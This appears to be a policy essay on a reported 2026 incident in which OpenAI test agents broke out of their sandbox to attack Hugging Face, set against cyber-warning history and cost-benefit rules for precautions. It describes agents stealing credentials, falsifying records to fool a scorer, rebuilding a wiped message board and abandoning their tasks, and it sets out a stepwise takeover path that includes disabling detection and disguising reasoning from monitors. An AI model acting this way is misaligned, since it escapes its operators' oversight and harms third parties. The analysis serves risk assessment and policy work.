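*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found no public example of an AI system seeking power against its makers' wishes. The July attack comes much closer to one. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might help the group. This is what we would expect from Carlsmith's argument that capable systems will tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Nobody had trained the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they did not need to be malicious to do it.

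Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, drew the most alarming conclusion. She writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the simple cheating of six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She had expected a few agents that had escaped separately, or several working for one leader. She was surprised by the number of agents, the effort they put into cheating and their willingness to fail their own tasks to help others.

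Cotra saw the evidence firsthand, but "50% of the way" has no clear meaning without a scale. Nobody knows how hard the remaining steps to a takeover are, so nobody can tell whether the July attack was halfway there from simple cheating.

Many others blame people. Advisor Perspectives' *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (2026) stresses that OpenAI had switched off normal safeguards, set the goal and supplied the tools, and sums up the episode as "Human failures all around". Recorded Future, a security company, calls it a governance failure and notes that human attackers already used most of the same techniques. Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, complains that stories about rogue agents have distracted the press from the AI companies' uncertain finances.

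OpenAI's tests support this view. When it gave the model ChatGPT's instructions and software, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold in some cases. OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

But OpenAI had improved that monitoring after the attack, using what it had learned about these agents, so the test does not show how well the monitoring would catch an unfamiliar plan. A hundredfold reduction may also be too small for a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once. If the reduction applied evenly to the 700 attackers, seven would remain, and a single agent set up the main message board.

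The monitoring works by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. In July the agents did little to disguise their reasoning, even while they were trying to falsify the record of their actions. That was fortunate for the investigators, but future agents may disguise their reasoning if they learn that people read it.

The two readings are compatible. A model's tendency to exceed its authority can explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI's mistakes made the attack possible. It is harder to say how much the incidents should change an estimate of eventual catastrophe. Suppose somebody thinks incidents like these were 90 percent likely if people will eventually lose control of AI and 60 percent likely if they won't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which would raise a 5 percent estimate to about 7 percent. The change is small because careless testing would probably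 produce such incidents in either case. Someone who thought agents would never cooperate against their operators should change their mind more.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, presents the main alternative to Carlsmith's picture. They expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did, and to remain a tool that people control. They think keeping control requires no technical breakthrough. Engineers already limit what unreliable systems can do by restricting their permissions, monitoring them and building in ways to shut them down. Companies would also want to see an AI system perform well on minor tasks before letting it make important decisions.

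They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities, in keeping with their doubts that anyone can estimate such risks. They have tried to make predictions that would show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. Many of the warnings about catastrophe lack predictions that could test them in this way.

Several facts about the July attack fit their view. The agents got out through a shared service that was connected to the internet, and OpenAI has since built test environments that are better isolated. A reader of Cotra's post asked why OpenAI had not used a computer with no connection to anything. Agents need some software to do their tasks, but OpenAI could have supplied it more safely.

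Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to grant a system access as it earns trust, but the July agents took access that nobody had granted. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens rejects the claim that controlling AI needs no breakthrough. She also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from "the effects arrive gradually" to "AI is like earlier technologies". A technology can spread slowly and still be new in an important way. She nevertheless thinks some of their policy conclusions may be right.

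Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Restrictions become less reliable when an agent is better at finding flaws than the people who built the restrictions, and in July the agents found several previously unknown flaws. Restrictions also make agents less useful. An agent with no network access can't manage a company's email or repair its servers, so competing firms have a reason to loosen the limits. Carlsmith expects some developers to use risky systems for this reason even after everyone knows about the danger.

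Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case for today's systems, because OpenAI could have prevented the July attack with known methods. Their case is weaker for systems that can outwit skilled security teams, since the success of ordinary methods has so far depended on those teams finding and closing most of the gaps.

The phrase "normal accident" counts against their position, though it can sound like support for it. The sociologist Charles Perrow used it for failures that are bound to happen in complicated systems whose parts affect one another quickly. If the Foundation for American Innovation is right to apply the term to the July attack, better management would reduce the number of such incidents without ending them.

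### Steps that nobody has demonstrated

In Cotra's account of how July could lead to a takeover, agents would first set up a hidden operation on an AI company's computers and disable the systems meant to find it. They would then draw newer and more capable models into the operation. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents would come to control how it built its next models. Finally, governments and armies that relied on those models would give them access to force.

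The table sets the things that agents would have to do against what they did in 2026.

| Step | What agents did in 2026 | What remains undemonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue a goal beyond the task | Some worked for the group instead of on their own task | A shared goal that outlasts the test and its scoring |
| Conceal it from people | About 7 percent of the transcripts studied contained falsified commands, mostly small trials to fool the scorer | Long-term concealment from people who are looking |
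| Survive removal | They rebuilt a message board after OpenAI had wiped it | Continuing to run where the operators can't shut them down |
| Gain resources | They used stolen credentials and other companies' servers for days | Getting enough money and computing power to support themselves |
| Shape later models | No known case outside experiments | Passing their goals on to a model that a company then relies on |
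| Gain physical power | No known case | Controlling weapons, factories or other things that people need to survive |

Some of these gaps are smaller than others. Agents that can falsify a record to fool a scorer could use the same method on human investigators, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that they had missed more skillful tampering. Surviving removal looks much harder. Hugging Face ended the intrusion by cutting off access, and OpenAI locked away the model responsible once it understood what had happened. The agents depended on OpenAI's computers, so they stopped working when OpenAI ended their runs.

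The later steps depend on people as well as on AI. Carlsmith lists obstacles that even a very capable system would face: computing power is expensive, chip factories take years to build, and physical experiments and large projects are hard to hide. An AI system could avoid many of these obstacles if a company or government willingly gave it the resources. The share of work that companies hand over to AI is therefore more relevant to the risk than another successful break-in.

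At the end of August, Cotra predicted that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. As with Amodei's warning about a botnet, a period with no reported incidents would not prove her wrong, and a company might also fail to find such an operation.

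## What warnings do to policy, and how to act on uncertain ones

Governments must decide how to respond to a warning before anyone can know whether it is right. American officials have been making such decisions about cyberattack warnings since the 1990s, and the results are a rough guide to how AI warnings may affect policy.

### What the cyber warnings produced

*Rethinking Cybersecurity* (Lewis, 2018) traces much of American cybersecurity policy to the Marsh commission of 1997, including the centers where companies in the same industry share information about threats. The electricity industry's center later co-wrote the fullest public account of the 2015 Ukrainian blackout, so warnings that were mostly wrong about the danger still produced something useful.

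In 2011 Lawson called US Cyber Command the most significant American response to fears of cyber doom, but a real intrusion probably did more than those fears to bring it about. William Lynn, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, wrote in *Defending a New Domain* (2010) that foreign spies had got into classified military networks in 2008 through an infected flash drive. The Pentagon ordered the command's creation in 2009.

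Real events also prompted most of the binding rules. The Senate blocked the Cybersecurity Act of 2012 for the second time about a month after Panetta's speech promoting it. Mandatory security standards for the American grid go back to a 2005 law that followed the accidental blackout of August 2003. Pipelines got mandatory rules within weeks of the Colonial Pipeline attack. Companies also responded to attacks. JPMorgan planned to spend $250 million a year on security after attackers flooded bank websites in 2012 and 2013, and its chief executive expected to double that after hackers broke into the bank in 2014, according to Clapper (2015), in *Worldwide Cyber Threats*.

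The main exception is the defense act for fiscal year 2021, which Lawson and Valeriano called the most significant cybersecurity legislation to date. Many of its provisions came from a commission whose report opened with a short story about Washington after a catastrophic cyberattack. Valeriano, a critic of cyber-doom stories, advised the commission.

Lawson mainly objects that talk of war gave the military a problem that is mostly crime, espionage and political protest. He cites a case in which the American military took down a jihadist web forum, disrupted other people's computers and undermined an American intelligence operation. He also feared that cyberattacks would provoke physical ones. The evidence on this since then is mixed at worst, because in 2019 President Trump used a cyber operation against Iran after canceling airstrikes.

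Defenders of the warnings can reply that the warnings made infrastructure harder to attack. *Cyber Threats to Our Nation's Critical Infrastructure* (Lewis, 2018) gives this claim limited support. Lewis told senators that large banks were fairly secure but the power grid was "not adequately defended", and that progress had been "too slow". The first federal policy on the subject was then 20 years old. Nobody can say how much of the progress came from the warnings and how much from the attacks.

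### Clapper's forecast and the surprise of 2016

According to Nextgov's *DNI worries about cumulative, not catastrophic, cyber threat* (2015), James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, told senators in February 2015 that the country had to prepare for a "cyber armageddon" but constantly faced smaller attacks. That September he wrote that the likelihood of a catastrophic attack "from any particular actor" was "remote at this time". He expected many low-level and moderate attacks whose costs would add up.

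His forecast has held up much better than Panetta's. But remote chances from several actors can add up to a larger one. If ten governments or groups each had an independent 1 percent chance of carrying out such an attack in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be almost 10 percent.

In 2016 Russia hacked political organizations, manipulated social media and spread propaganda to influence the American election. It also probed election systems in 21 states, though *Senate Hearing 115-862* records no evidence that it changed the outcome of the vote. Lewis, quoted by C4ISRNET, said that by concentrating on infrastructure the United States had built a "cyber Maginot Line", a reference to the French forts that the German army went around in 1940.

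The charge plausibly describes where officials' attention went, but it is weaker at explaining why Russia succeeded. Clapper had rejected the doom scenario, yet his September statement mentioned Russian propaganda only in passing and used industrial control systems as its example of Russian hacking. That same month, the FBI phoned the Democratic National Committee to warn of Russian hackers in its network, and the committee's staff did little about it. Better follow-up on that warning might have helped more than a different theory of the threat.

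Critics can say of any priority that it distracts defenders from other threats. In 2018 Rob Knake, a former White House official, argued that concentrating on election interference might mean preparing for a repeat of the last attack while Russia prepared to attack the grid. Two years later Lawson and Valeriano blamed worry about the 2020 election for the failure to notice the SolarWinds intrusions. A surprise nearly always comes from somewhere defenders weren't watching, so it doesn't prove that they chose the wrong priorities.

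The Maginot Line is an awkward comparison for another reason. CSIS's *Deterrence and Cyber Strategy* points out that the forts did deter a direct assault. Lewis writes that protecting infrastructure led opponents to find other ways to do harm, which would mean the protection worked. But he also argues that these opponents never wanted to cause a catastrophe, in which case the protection had little to do with their choice.

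### A norm without an enforcer

In July 2015 experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed at the United Nations on voluntary norms for cyberspace. Under one norm, states should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure, contrary to their obligations under international law. On December 23 the General Assembly called on all countries to be guided by the experts' report, and the same day Russia's Sandworm hackers cut power to parts of Ukraine.

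The experts had provided no inspectors, penalties or procedure for deciding who was responsible for an attack. American prosecutors took almost five years to charge anyone. The norm gave governments agreed language for condemning such attacks, and it may have discouraged some that nobody knows about. But Russia, which had endorsed it, attacked Ukraine's grid again in 2016 and 2022. Lewis argues that norms change behavior only if they "have teeth", meaning sanctions and other retaliation short of force.

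The norm fits AI agents badly because it applies to intentional damage by states, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without instructions from a government or anyone else. Another norm on the same list says that states should not knowingly allow wrongful cyber activity from their territory. That might cover a government that learned of such an attack and let it continue, but in July even OpenAI took more than a week to learn of the attack.

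Telling the agent about the norm would not be enough either, because some of the July agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task and carried on. The norm therefore has to bind the people who build and run the agent, since they can limit its access and courts can punish them. Compliance would be easier to check than a government's in one respect, because outsiders can test a copy of a model thousands of times, though the model may behave differently in real use.

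### When a doubtful warning is worth acting on

Weather forecasters use a simple rule for deciding when a precaution is worthwhile. For a warning about infrastructure or AI, one can write it as:

share of the risk removed × probability × loss > cost

Suppose a $1 billion program would halve the chance of a cyberattack that would do $200 billion of damage. If the attack were otherwise certain, the program would prevent an expected loss of $100 billion, which is 100 times its cost. The program is therefore worth paying for if the probability of the attack without it is above 1 percent.

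A government that acted on 100 separate warnings, each with a probability of exactly 1 percent, should expect one disaster and 99 false alarms. It would break even. The number of acceptable false alarms depends on how cheap the precaution is:

| Cost as a share of the loss prevented | Lowest probability worth acting on | False alarms per true one at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 |
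| 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 999 |

So even decades of cyber warnings that did not come true could have justified cheap precautions. But the rule doesn't help an official who knows only that an attack "could" happen, because the amount worth spending depends on how likely the attack is. At Henderson and colleagues' estimated rate of one $200 billion cyber loss every 206 years, halving the risk is worth up to about $485 million a year. If the chance of the same loss were one in three, the figure Bridgewater gave for its less precisely defined attack, halving it would be worth about $33 billion.

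The loss from extinction is so large that its probability matters less. Valuing 8 billion lives at only $1 million each gives $8 quadrillion. Even if the probability is the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, removing a hundredth of that risk would be worth about $300 billion. People with very different estimates of the danger could agree on large precautions if they agreed that the precautions worked. But Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI would probably increase the risk, in which case the first term in the rule is negative.

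The rule is also open to abuse, because anyone can justify almost any expense by claiming a large enough loss and a probability that nobody can check. A government should therefore ask for evidence that a measure would reduce the risk, as well as evidence of the danger.

### What false alarms cost

People who have heard many false alarms may ignore a true one, and the rule above leaves out that risk. The economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter measured it for American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 by comparing areas where different shares of the warnings had been false. Where that share was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between areas), expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and injuries 14 to 32 percent higher.

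The areas may have differed in ways that the two economists could not fully account for, but the effect appeared however they defined the areas and periods. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*) that reducing false alarms had merit, although forecasters who do so may miss some storms or give less notice.

Warnings can be worth issuing before forecasters are sure. By some estimates, about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, yet earlier research found that warnings reduced injuries by more than 40 percent at some lead times.

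The rule can account for lost trust. In the example above, if each false alarm did another $1 billion of harm by making people less responsive to later warnings, the lowest probability worth acting on would rise from 1 percent to about 2 percent. The government should then accept about 50 false alarms for each true one instead of 99.

Nobody has measured this effect for warnings about cyberattacks or AI. It could be quite different, because a family under a tornado warning shelters briefly and soon learns whether the storm came, whereas acting on an AI warning may require a government to change its laws over a danger that nobody can rule out for years.

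The weather service's plan to attach probabilities to tornado warnings would suit AI warnings too. By one estimate, the change would save lives and reduce the total cost of tornadoes by $76 million to $139 million a year. Someone who gives a 5 percent chance of disaster loses less credibility when nothing happens than someone who implies that disaster is coming.

### Whether a smaller disaster would lead to action

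Some people, including Greg Jensen of Bridgewater, expect governments to act on AI only after a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that makes the larger danger believable.

The cyber record suggests that governments respond to shocks mainly by fixing the problem they have just seen, as with the pipeline rules. If criminals used AI to cause a blackout, the likely response would be better security at power companies, including more AI for their defenders. Anthropic argued in 2025, after spies misused Claude, that the abilities that helped the attackers were also crucial for defense. Such defenses may be a sensible answer to misuse, but they would do little to prevent a loss of control over AI.

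Advocates of halting AI development give other reasons not to wait for a warning shot. Investigators might never establish that AI had helped someone make a pathogen, since they still disagree about where Covid-19 came from. Attacks might also get worse so gradually that no single one shocked the public. Even a terrible shock may not be enough, they say, because governments have neglected many precautions against another pandemic. These are good reasons not to count on a warning shot, but they don't show that halting development now would do more good than harm.

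The Hugging Face attack is a small test of the idea. It hurt nobody, yet within months the companies promised to admit outside evaluators and Amodei proposed a law. The companies had seen their own systems misbehave, so they could not blame everything on criminals. But most of what followed was voluntary, so companies can back out more easily than if a law bound them.

### Measures that both sides can support

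Governments can take some precautions without first settling whether AI could cause a catastrophe, because those precautions are worthwhile even if AI only makes ordinary attacks and accidents more common. Other precautions make sense only if something much worse is possible.

| Measure | Benefit if AI only worsens ordinary attacks and accidents | Benefit if people could lose control of AI | Main weakness |
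|---|---|---|---|
| Manual controls, spare equipment and backups | Shorter outages, whatever the cause | Essential services could run while people shut AI systems down | Little help after a permanent loss of control |
| Incident reporting | Others can fix the same weakness | Evidence of how often agents exceed their authority | Companies may miss incidents or play them down |
| Independent testing | Finds flaws before criminals use them | May reveal dangerous abilities or behavior | Models may behave differently in use |
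| Preparing to pause | Small | A pause could begin quickly | No benefit if nobody uses it |
| Pausing development | Delays harms and benefits alike | More time to make systems safe | Expensive, and rivals may continue |

Lewis's views are good evidence that the first three measures do not depend on fear of catastrophe. He dismisses warnings of both cyber and AI catastrophe, but in 2018 he asked the Senate for "a full accounting of incidents" and a national team to test utilities' defenses without notice. He argued that a company that refused to report a breach or submit to a test probably had something wrong with it, and added that research shows disclosure hurts investors' confidence only temporarily.

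If companies also recorded the runs that went well, reporting could also show how often AI agents misbehave, which METR's count of incidents cannot. Governments should expect such a system to take time. Congress passed a law in 2022 that would make infrastructure companies report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but regulators missed their 2025 deadline for writing the detailed rules.

Lawson proposed resilience as the alternative to military control, and he thought it came mostly from ordinary repair and maintenance. Crews who restore power after storms practice much of what they would need after a cyberattack. This argument is strong for attacks on infrastructure but much weaker for loss of control over an AI system, because the system might resist the recovery.

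Pausing development is the measure that depends most on the catastrophe claim. It would delay useful products as well as dangerous ones, so to justify it, the loss it prevents has to be enormous or fairly likely. The employees who signed the July letter asked for a smaller step, the tools to slow development if that became necessary. Governments and companies could also agree in advance which test results would trigger a pause. Skeptics would have a reason to accept that plan, since it would delay little unless the evidence they are asking for appeared.

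### The assessor Smith asked for

All of this depends on someone trustworthy judging the evidence. In 1998 George Smith wanted an independent group to do this, with no financial ties to the industry and no secret findings. Two international bodies now do part of that job for AI.

One is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and UN News (2026) describes its role as "scientific rather than regulatory". The panel released its first findings on July 1, 2026 (Fudan University, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released*, 2026). The other is the group of experts behind the International AI Safety Report.

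Both publish their findings, so they meet Smith's condition about secrecy. It is less clear that the UN panel is free of financial ties, because some of its members come from the private sector, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information center in Washington. Yoshua Bengio, who led the safety report, co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. A skeptic could fairly object that Bengio, one of the best-known people giving the warnings, helps lead both reviews of them, though his part in the extinction statement and the intelligence-explosion paper is not a financial interest. In its favor, the safety report lists gaps in the evidence for loss of control.

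A more serious problem is access, because both groups mainly assess evidence that others have produced. UNRIC's *AI explained* says the UN panel found that AI companies carry out many of the safety assessments. METR's investigators saw much more inside OpenAI, but the company set the terms of their access.

The European Commission comes closer to having the necessary power. The EU's AI Act lets it demand documents from the makers of the most powerful models and appoint independent experts to test them. But it is a regulator with its own policies to defend, and it has to protect trade secrets. Smith's assessor would need the Commission's power to inspect and the scientific panels' freedom to publish, and no existing body has both.
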